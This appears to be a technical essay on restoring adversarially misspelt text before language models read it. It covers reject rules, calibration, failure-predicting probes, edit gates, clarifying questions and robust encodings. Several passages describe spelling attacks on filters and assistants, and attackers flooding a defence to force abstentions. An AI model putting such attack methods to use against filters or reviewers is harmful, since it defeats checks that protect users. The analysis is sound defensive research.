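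A silent error may do no harm or a great deal. Suppose a visible error loses ten minutes of work, and 99 in 100 silent errors are harmless while the other does harm equivalent to losing 100 hours. The average silent error is then equivalent to losing an hour, which is six times the loss from a visible one and well above 1.67, even though nearly all silent errors do no harm. The share of harmful errors can be higher in medical text. Mehandru and colleagues cite research on hospital discharge instructions in which errors by Google Translate created a risk of significant clinical harm in 2% of sentences translated into Spanish and 8% of those translated into Chinese.

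Harmful errors are also often small. Harrington and colleagues found 17 places where the software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, such as "both of you" for "both of us". In a police interview, that could change who appears to have been involved. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, found that models transcribing scanned pages replaced people, organisations and countries with others of the same kind, mostly where the page was perfectly legible.

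Records are also copied into other documents. Britain's Ministry of Justice uses a system called Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise probation meetings, and Harrington and colleagues note that staff may check only the summary. If a nonsensical phrase survives summarising, it might make a reader stop. A fluent error would probably appear there as an ordinary statement of fact. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so errors can spread through training data too.

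Even a correct restoration is a mistake when a record must be kept exactly as written. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, printed pages on which they had altered about 5% of the characters, and asked 15 systems to copy out the text exactly. Some of the models changed scrambled words back to the originals without saying so. Google's Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the scrambled English words, Qwen3.5-4B restored 27%, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model made for transcribing documents, restored 59%. Traditional software that reads character by character never restored any. These changes would count as successes for a restoration defence, but a court may need to know exactly how a name was spelt in a contract, or that a threatening note contained a particular misspelling.

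Scrambling some of the words on a page also raised one model's error rate on the undamaged words, to 7.3 times its rate on clean pages. A reviewer who checks only the passages damaged in the original would miss those errors.

The argument against fluent errors is therefore strongest for records, but it depends on somebody checking the visible errors. If staff file transcripts without reading them, "rsxrdeo" will stay in the record too, and the patient's doctor may not discover the gap until the information is needed.

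### An assistant that acts on instructions

An assistant that sends messages, makes payments or changes files uses a model to read the restored text, as a filter does, but it can also ask the user questions. If it receives "send the money to Aнn4x", it can ask who the recipient is. If the restorer has changed this to "send the money to Omar", the assistant has no reason to ask, and the user may discover the mistake only after the money has gone.

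The ratio S/V depends on the action. Asking which song to play takes the user about as long as stopping the wrong one, so S/V is near 1 and a fluent guess is reasonable. A question before a payment takes the same few seconds, but paying the wrong person may be thousands of times worse. A developer therefore shouldn't choose one restorer for everything an assistant does, because a guess that is fine for a search may be unacceptable for deleting a file.

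All of this assumes that the assistant asks when the text is broken, and it may not. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, Llama3.1-70B usually answered the damaged problems without restoring them first. A more capable model will read many broken words correctly, but it may guess the rest without telling anyone, which hides a failure that was visible in the restorer's output. If the assistant asks about fewer than 40% of the instructions it can't read, the word-by-word method loses its advantage on the figures in the simple example, even for payments.

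Garg and Beck describe silent failure on corrupted input as an oversight problem and argue that a deployed system needs to identify risky inputs before it acts on the output. The 10% of inputs that their classifier rated riskiest contained 2.6 times as many failures as a random 10% would have. A random tenth would contain about a tenth of the failures, so the classifier caught roughly a quarter. That would be a useful reduction for an assistant that plays music, but an assistant that makes payments would still leave the other three-quarters unflagged.

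## When a defence should decline to restore

When a corrupted input has several plausible originals, a defence that must always return text can only guess, whereas one that can abstain flags the input instead of restoring it.

The defence then has three options for each input: pass it on unchanged, restore it, or abstain. *PRISM* (2026), a framework for checking predictions after a model has made them, uses a rule that carries over easily to restoration. Let r be the estimated risk that the text is damaged, and v a score for how well the evidence supports the proposed restoration. The rule is then

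$$\text{outcome}=\begin{cases}\text{pass on} & \text{if } r\le\tau_r\\ \text{restore} & \text{if } r>\tau_r \text{ and } v\ge\tau_v\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the developer sets both thresholds, τ<sub>r</sub> and τ<sub>v</sub>, on validation data beforehand. The rule needs two scores because evidence of damage is not evidence that a repair is right. Anybody can see that something is wrong with "essacf to tufai rsxrdeo", but that doesn't make "space to turn us over" any more likely to be correct.

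### The reject rule

Suppose the best candidate has probability p of being right. A correct restoration costs nothing, a wrong one costs E, and abstaining costs A. Restoring costs (1 − p)E on average, so abstaining is cheaper when A < (1 − p)E. With c = A/E, the relative cost of abstaining, this becomes

$$\text{abstain if}\quad p<1-c$$

This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. The table applies it to three tasks with invented costs.

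| Task | Cost of asking | Cost of a wrong guess | c | Restore only if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a song | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| Filing a note | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Making a payment | 5 seconds | 5 hours | 1/3,600 | 0.9997 |

The cost can vary from one input to the next, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x) for this reason. The same restorer can therefore guess at song titles and abstain on payments. "They leave", with its probability of 0.4, would be worth returning only if abstaining cost at least 60% as much as an error. (The break-even point between silent and visible errors contained the same 0.6, because an error that everybody notices works much like an abstention.)

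For a whole message, p has to be the probability that the entire restoration is right. If a restorer is 99% sure of each word and its errors are independent, it restores a ten-word message correctly 90% of the time and a forty-word message only 67% of the time. With the threshold for filing a note, the short message would barely qualify for restoration, and the defence would abstain on the long one.

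The simple rule also treats all wrong restorations as equally bad. If "in a boat" and "on a boat" each have a probability of 0.5, it advises against filing the note, although either version would do. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of candidates that mean the same. A more general one is to give each mistake its own cost, L(s′, s), for returning s′ when the original was s, and to abstain if even the best choice is too expensive on average:

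$$\min_{s'}\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,L(s',s)>A$$

With this version, a 5% chance of turning "not safe" into "now safe" can be reason enough to abstain.

### Why fluency cannot supply the probability

Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold p is on. For example, when c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96 (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) slightly overstates the requirement when it says that the rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, which it says nobody has in practice.

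Near the threshold, though, the probabilities have to be calibrated. A restorer is calibrated if 90% of the restorations to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose an overconfident restorer reports 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time. With c = 0.1, it restores the text, and its average loss is three times the loss from abstaining.

A language model can easily score how fluent a sentence is, but that score estimates the prior, P(s), and the rule uses the posterior, P(s | x). The restoration "To the dogs running in the grass" is equally fluent whatever the damaged text was. Under heavy damage, a whole-sentence restorer tends to return sentences with a high prior whether or not they are right, so fluency is little help in deciding which ones to trust. A correctly restored rare name can even score lower than an incorrect common word.

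The probability that a model assigns to its own output after reading the input comes closer, but it still isn't the probability that the output is right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, points out that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer because the answer follows from its own faulty reasoning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a more general result about perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a wide class of language models, if the model is right and highly confident on a long enough input, there must be another input on which it is wrong and almost certain. The experiments involved copying strings of bits, which is relevant because restoring text mostly means copying it. An attacker needs to find only one such input, though the proof doesn't show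 that they are common.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a partial correction. It subtracts the score that the model would give the same output if the input were empty of content:

$$C=\log P(\hat s\mid x)-\log P(\hat s\mid x_0)$$

Here ŝ is the output and x<sub>0</sub> the contentless input. If the second term is a fair estimate of the prior, Bayes' rule turns C into log P(x | ŝ) − log P(x), which measures how strongly the damaged text supports this output. A stock phrase that the model would produce from almost anything scores near zero. Fitting a curve to a small set of examples with known answers can then convert C into a probability.

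Such a curve is reliable only for inputs that resemble those examples. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes two reasons to reject an input, ambiguity and novelty. A payment request with the name deleted is ambiguous. The probability is split between Anna and Omar, so p is low and Chow's rule works. With a new kind of spelling attack, the problem is novelty, and p itself may be wrong. For example, a restorer calibrated on keyboard typos could give a high p to wrong restorations of words respelt by sound.

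The same work uses conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from past examples and guarantees an error rate without assuming any particular distribution. The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the past ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to submit inputs that don't.

### Detecting damage and predicting failure

A simpler policy would be to abstain whenever the text looks damaged. Detecting damage is fairly easy. Zhu and colleagues' detector looks for rare words, tokens to which a small language model assigns low probability, and words that the tokeniser splits into unusually many pieces. Without seeing the clean text, it found damaged words with an F1 score of 0.77–0.81. (F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the damaged words and raises few false alarms.) The repairs that followed still did not consistently improve accuracy.

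A defence that locates every error may still fail to repair them. In one experiment in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, the model Qwen3-8B received the exact location of every error in a set of scanned texts and wrote a replacement for each. The error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. Of the 3,261 replacements that changed anything, only 331 matched the correct text. The experiment tested one small model with one prompt, and the model did better when it rewrote whole passages.

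Garg and Beck measured both on the same inputs. They damaged questions by deleting words, replacing them with words such as "the", shuffling the inner letters of words or inserting irrelevant sentences. Shuffling produced "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly", while deletion reduced the same sentence to "George wants to hands rubbing." Both are obviously damaged, but deletion also removed the information that George wants to warm his hands.

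They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the hidden states (internal numbers) of five language models. One kind of probe had to tell whether the text was damaged, and another whether the model would answer wrongly. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen input that failed a higher risk score than a randomly chosen input that succeeded. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

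The probes detected damage with an AUC of about 0.96–1.00. They predicted failure with an AUC of only 0.75–0.80, depending on the model, so in at least a fifth of pairs made up of one failure and one success, they rated the success as more likely to fail.

When Garg and Beck flagged the 10% of inputs with the highest risk scores, they caught 16–33% of all failures. The 10% limit explains much of this low catch rate. Between 58% and 77% of the flagged inputs did fail, so a perfect probe that flagged the same number would have caught only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many failures. The same figures imply that the models answered more than half of the damaged inputs correctly. A defence that abstained on every input with detectable damage would therefore turn away more inputs that the models get right than inputs they get wrong.

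These results probably overstate how well the failure probe works by a little. Its data mixed mild and severe damage, and Garg and Beck warn that a probe trained this way can succeed partly by recognising how severe the damage is. The probe may therefore be less useful for choosing between two equally damaged messages. "Failure" also meant a wrong answer rather than a wrong restoration, and a model can misread a multiple-choice question and still pick the right option.

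The method also needs access to the model's internals. A developer who runs an open model can read its hidden state, but one who rents a commercial model usually receives only text, perhaps with some token probabilities.

### Keeping or reverting each edit

A defence doesn't have to accept or refuse a restoration as a whole. *Rewrite, Then Veto* describes a system for scanned documents that judges every change separately:

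1. A large language model rewrites the whole passage.
2. A program lines up the rewrite with the input, character by character, and groups the differences into separate edits.
3. A much smaller model, the gate, receives each edit with 60 characters of the input on either side and estimates the probability that it is an improvement.
4. Edits that score below about 0.5 go back to the original text.

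On the test sets of the 2026 competition for correcting scanned documents, the gate improved the output of all five language models. For Qwen2.5-72B, the error rate fell from 1.49% to 1.06%, compared with 2.26% for the uncorrected text. The competition's preference score, which penalises corrections that make a passage worse, rose from 0.61 to 0.84.

A version of the gate that used only the two texts, with no access to the rewriting model, had almost the same error rates. The rewriting model's own token probabilities were a weak guide to which edits were right, with an AUC of 0.62–0.63. The gate's AUC was about 0.95 on comparable edits and 0.87–0.91 on the test sets. A separate judge can apparently use a lot of information that the rewriting model's confidence doesn't capture.

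However, the gate raised the error rate of the competition's winning system from 0.50% to 0.65%. The developer had set the threshold using less accurate models. Most of the winner's edits were right, including most of those the gate rejected. This is another example of the calibration problem, because the same score should have meant a higher probability of a correct edit for the better system.

Reverting an edit also leaves any damage in place without warning, so the result counts as an untouched word rather than an abstention. A reader or downstream model would benefit only if the defence marked the word as doubtful.

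### Repairing only with a confident candidate

Zhu and colleagues tested a cautious repairer that changed a word only if a known word was one edit away. It did no significant harm to clean prompts but didn't reliably improve accuracy. One likely reason is that its only test for confidence was whether such a word existed, so it could accept a wrong word that was the only candidate in the dictionary. The detector doesn't flag a damaged number, because it is still a valid number, so the repairer never tests it.

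Asking a language model to be careful may not work much better. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own drafts without the audio. They instructed it, "If unsure, leave the fragment unchanged," but it still introduced errors into 13–32% of the error-free drafts. Some of these were only differences in spelling conventions, but in one medical dictation the model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

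### Comparing several restorations

If a restorer samples its answers from the posterior, the defence can estimate the restorer's uncertainty by running it several times. With the two-word message, five draws would all agree only about 1.5% of the time, so a defence that abstains on any disagreement would nearly always abstain. If the best candidate had a probability of 0.9, all five would agree 59% of the time.

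The method needs many samples when errors would do serious harm. To be 95% confident that the chance of a different answer is below 1%, a defence needs about 300 samples that all agree. For the payment in the table, it would need more than 10,000. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the restorer makes every time. If the restorer is strongly biased towards a stock phrase, all the samples may contain that phrase.

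Different models are less likely to share a bias, and *Rewrite, Then Veto* gives some evidence that their agreement is informative. One version pooled the edits of four specially trained models. On held-out training data, the best threshold for accepting an edit was a gate score of 0.779 if one model proposed it, 0.310 if two did, and 0.012 if three or four did, so an edit proposed by at least three models needed almost no support from the gate. The pooled system had an error rate of 0.69%, against 0.85% for the single model chosen in advance as the reference. Adding several sampled rewrites to the pools made every pool worse.

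That experiment used agreement to choose edits, not to decide when to abstain, and the scans were only lightly damaged. It suggests that a second model is a better check than a second attempt, but it does not show how well either would work on a sentence like the headline about China.

### Passing the original along

The defence can also give the downstream model both the damaged text and the restoration. Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested something similar in speech recognition by giving Gemini the recording along with the transcript it was correcting. The table shows the share of error-free transcripts in which Gemini introduced at least one error.

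| Recordings | Own draft, no audio | Own draft, with audio | Another system's transcript, no audio | Another system's transcript, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, computer-generated speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

With the audio, Gemini left "loss of hair" unchanged. It also corrected another system's "see you soon" to "seizure", which nobody could have guessed from the text. But it was less likely to make good changes to its own drafts. For example, it didn't correct the misspelt drug name "forxa" to "forxiga", as it had without the audio.

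The prompts with and without audio also differed, so the audio may not explain the whole effect. Voxtral, an open model that rarely edits anything, showed no consistent drop in new errors.

The comparison with damaged text is loose because a recording contains information that its transcript has lost, whereas the restorer has already processed everything in a damaged message. Passing the damaged message along with the restoration can still help, because a stronger downstream model may detect that "space" is a poor match for "essacf", or at least that the passage is doubtful. But this also exposes the downstream model to the attacker's spelling, which the defence was meant to remove.

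### Asking the sender

None of these methods can recover a name that the attacker has deleted, but the sender can supply it. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a system for live speech recognition that asks the speaker about doubtful stretches of a few words. It identifies each stretch by quoting the words on either side, as in "I didn't catch what you said between" one word and the other. A language model then uses the reply to revise that stretch and can't change anything else.

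Parashar and colleagues trained the system to predict whether a clearer recording would change the transcript, not whether the transcript contains an error, because some errors survive repetition. If a recogniser writes "there" for "their", repeating the word won't correct it. The same distinction matters for text. It is worth asking the sender about a word that an attack has scrambled, but if the sender spells a name in an unusual way, the reply will contain the same spelling.

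On recordings of meetings with distant microphones, where about 30% of words were wrong, asking questions removed 16% of the word errors when the replies were taken from each speaker's close microphone and 23% when they were computer-generated. No real person answered the questions, so both figures may be optimistic. A language model that chose among the recogniser's best guesses without asking anyone removed 6%.

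The burden was also considerable. Parashar and colleagues scored it per minute as the number of interruptions plus 0.05 for every repeated word, and these results required a score of about 6. That could mean five questions a minute, each asking for four words to be repeated. People would hardly put up with this in a meeting, but a single question before a payment would be easier to accept.

Asking the sender for a cleaner copy makes sense only if the sender wants the message to be understood. If the sender is the attacker, the request gives them another chance to attack.

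### Robust encodings

The robust encodings of Jones and colleagues give similarly spelt words a shared code instead of restoring them, so the choice between guessing and abstaining does not arise.

To build the codes, they took 100,000 common words and linked any two that could turn into the same typo. "At" and "aunt" are linked, for example, because both can become "aut". In the simplest version, all words connected by a chain of links share a code. This puts "at" and "about" together through the rare word "abet", although they have no typo in common. A better version starts with every word on its own and merges groups only while this improves the score

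$$\Phi=\gamma\,\text{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$$

where Stab rewards groupings that give all the typos of a word the same code, and Fid rewards keeping common words apart. The best weight γ for film reviews was 0.3. A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most common one, so "aet" counts as "at".

Jones and colleagues allowed attacks to make one edit inside each word, with the first and last letters fixed. Because so few codes are possible, they could check every such attack. For 66% of film reviews, all the attacked versions produced the same codes. The 71.3% accuracy they reported is therefore the worst case under these attacks. Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser scored 35.3%, but that figure comes from a limited search for damaging typos, so its worst-case accuracy is probably lower.

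The guarantee covers only the listed edits. It doesn't cover "wronsing" for "running", because the first letter has changed. The codes lower accuracy on clean text, but they still suit a spam filter, which has to label every message without asking for clarification. They are useless for a medical record or an assistant, which need the words themselves.

### Attackers who want the defence to abstain

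If a system stops when it receives damaged text, an attacker can deliberately damage text to stop it. The risk depends on whose text is damaged. Spammers who garble their own messages until the filter abstains mostly block their own messages, if the filter holds them back. The danger is greater when the attacker can alter other people's text, such as a shared document, or when all abstentions go to the same few reviewers.

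Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 messages a day and normally receive 500. If an attacker sends 9,500 garbled messages, the queue grows to 10,000. Reviewers who take messages in random order then reach only about 50 of the 500 genuine ones.

A limit on abstentions still leaves a defence open to attack. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes methods that keep the share of rejected inputs below a fixed value. An attacker could use up that limit with rubbish and then send the message that matters, which the defence would have to restore by guessing. Separate limits for each sender would be harder to exhaust, and asking senders for a cleaner copy moves the work from reviewers to senders.

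An attacker could damage a text to force a restoration defence to abstain. There seems to be no published measurement of this attack, so its practical importance is unknown. The possibility is a good reason not to send every abstention to a person. It is a weaker reason to go back to guessing, because the same damage could then force a wrong restoration.

### People whose ordinary writing looks damaged

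Abstention also burdens people who haven't attacked anything. Writers with dyslexia, language learners and people who write in dialect may trigger it far more often than others. If a defence abstained on 1% of most people's messages but 10% of one person's, and everyone sent 20 messages a day, that person would have to rewrite two messages a day and the others one every five days.

Parashar and colleagues raise the same concern about speech. Recognisers make more errors with accents that are rare in their training data, so people with those accents may be interrupted more often. They did not measure this and recommend doing so before anyone deploys such a system. Their results weakly suggest that worse input brings more questions for less benefit. At dinner parties, where the recogniser got about 64% of words wrong, a burden of 7 per minute removed 13–18% of the errors, while in the meetings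 a burden of 6 per minute removed 16–23%. But this difference came from noise and overlapping talk, not from accents.

Removing abstention wouldn't help these writers, because a defence that has trouble with their messages will also restore more of them wrongly, and the writers may never find out. A question at least lets them correct the mistake. Developers can check calibration separately for each group. If the restorer is right 95% of the time on a learner's misspellings but reports a confidence of only 0.8, it will ask many unnecessary questions. It may also make sense to raise c, the relative penalty for asking, for someone who has already answered several questions that day, since repeated interruptions become more annoying.
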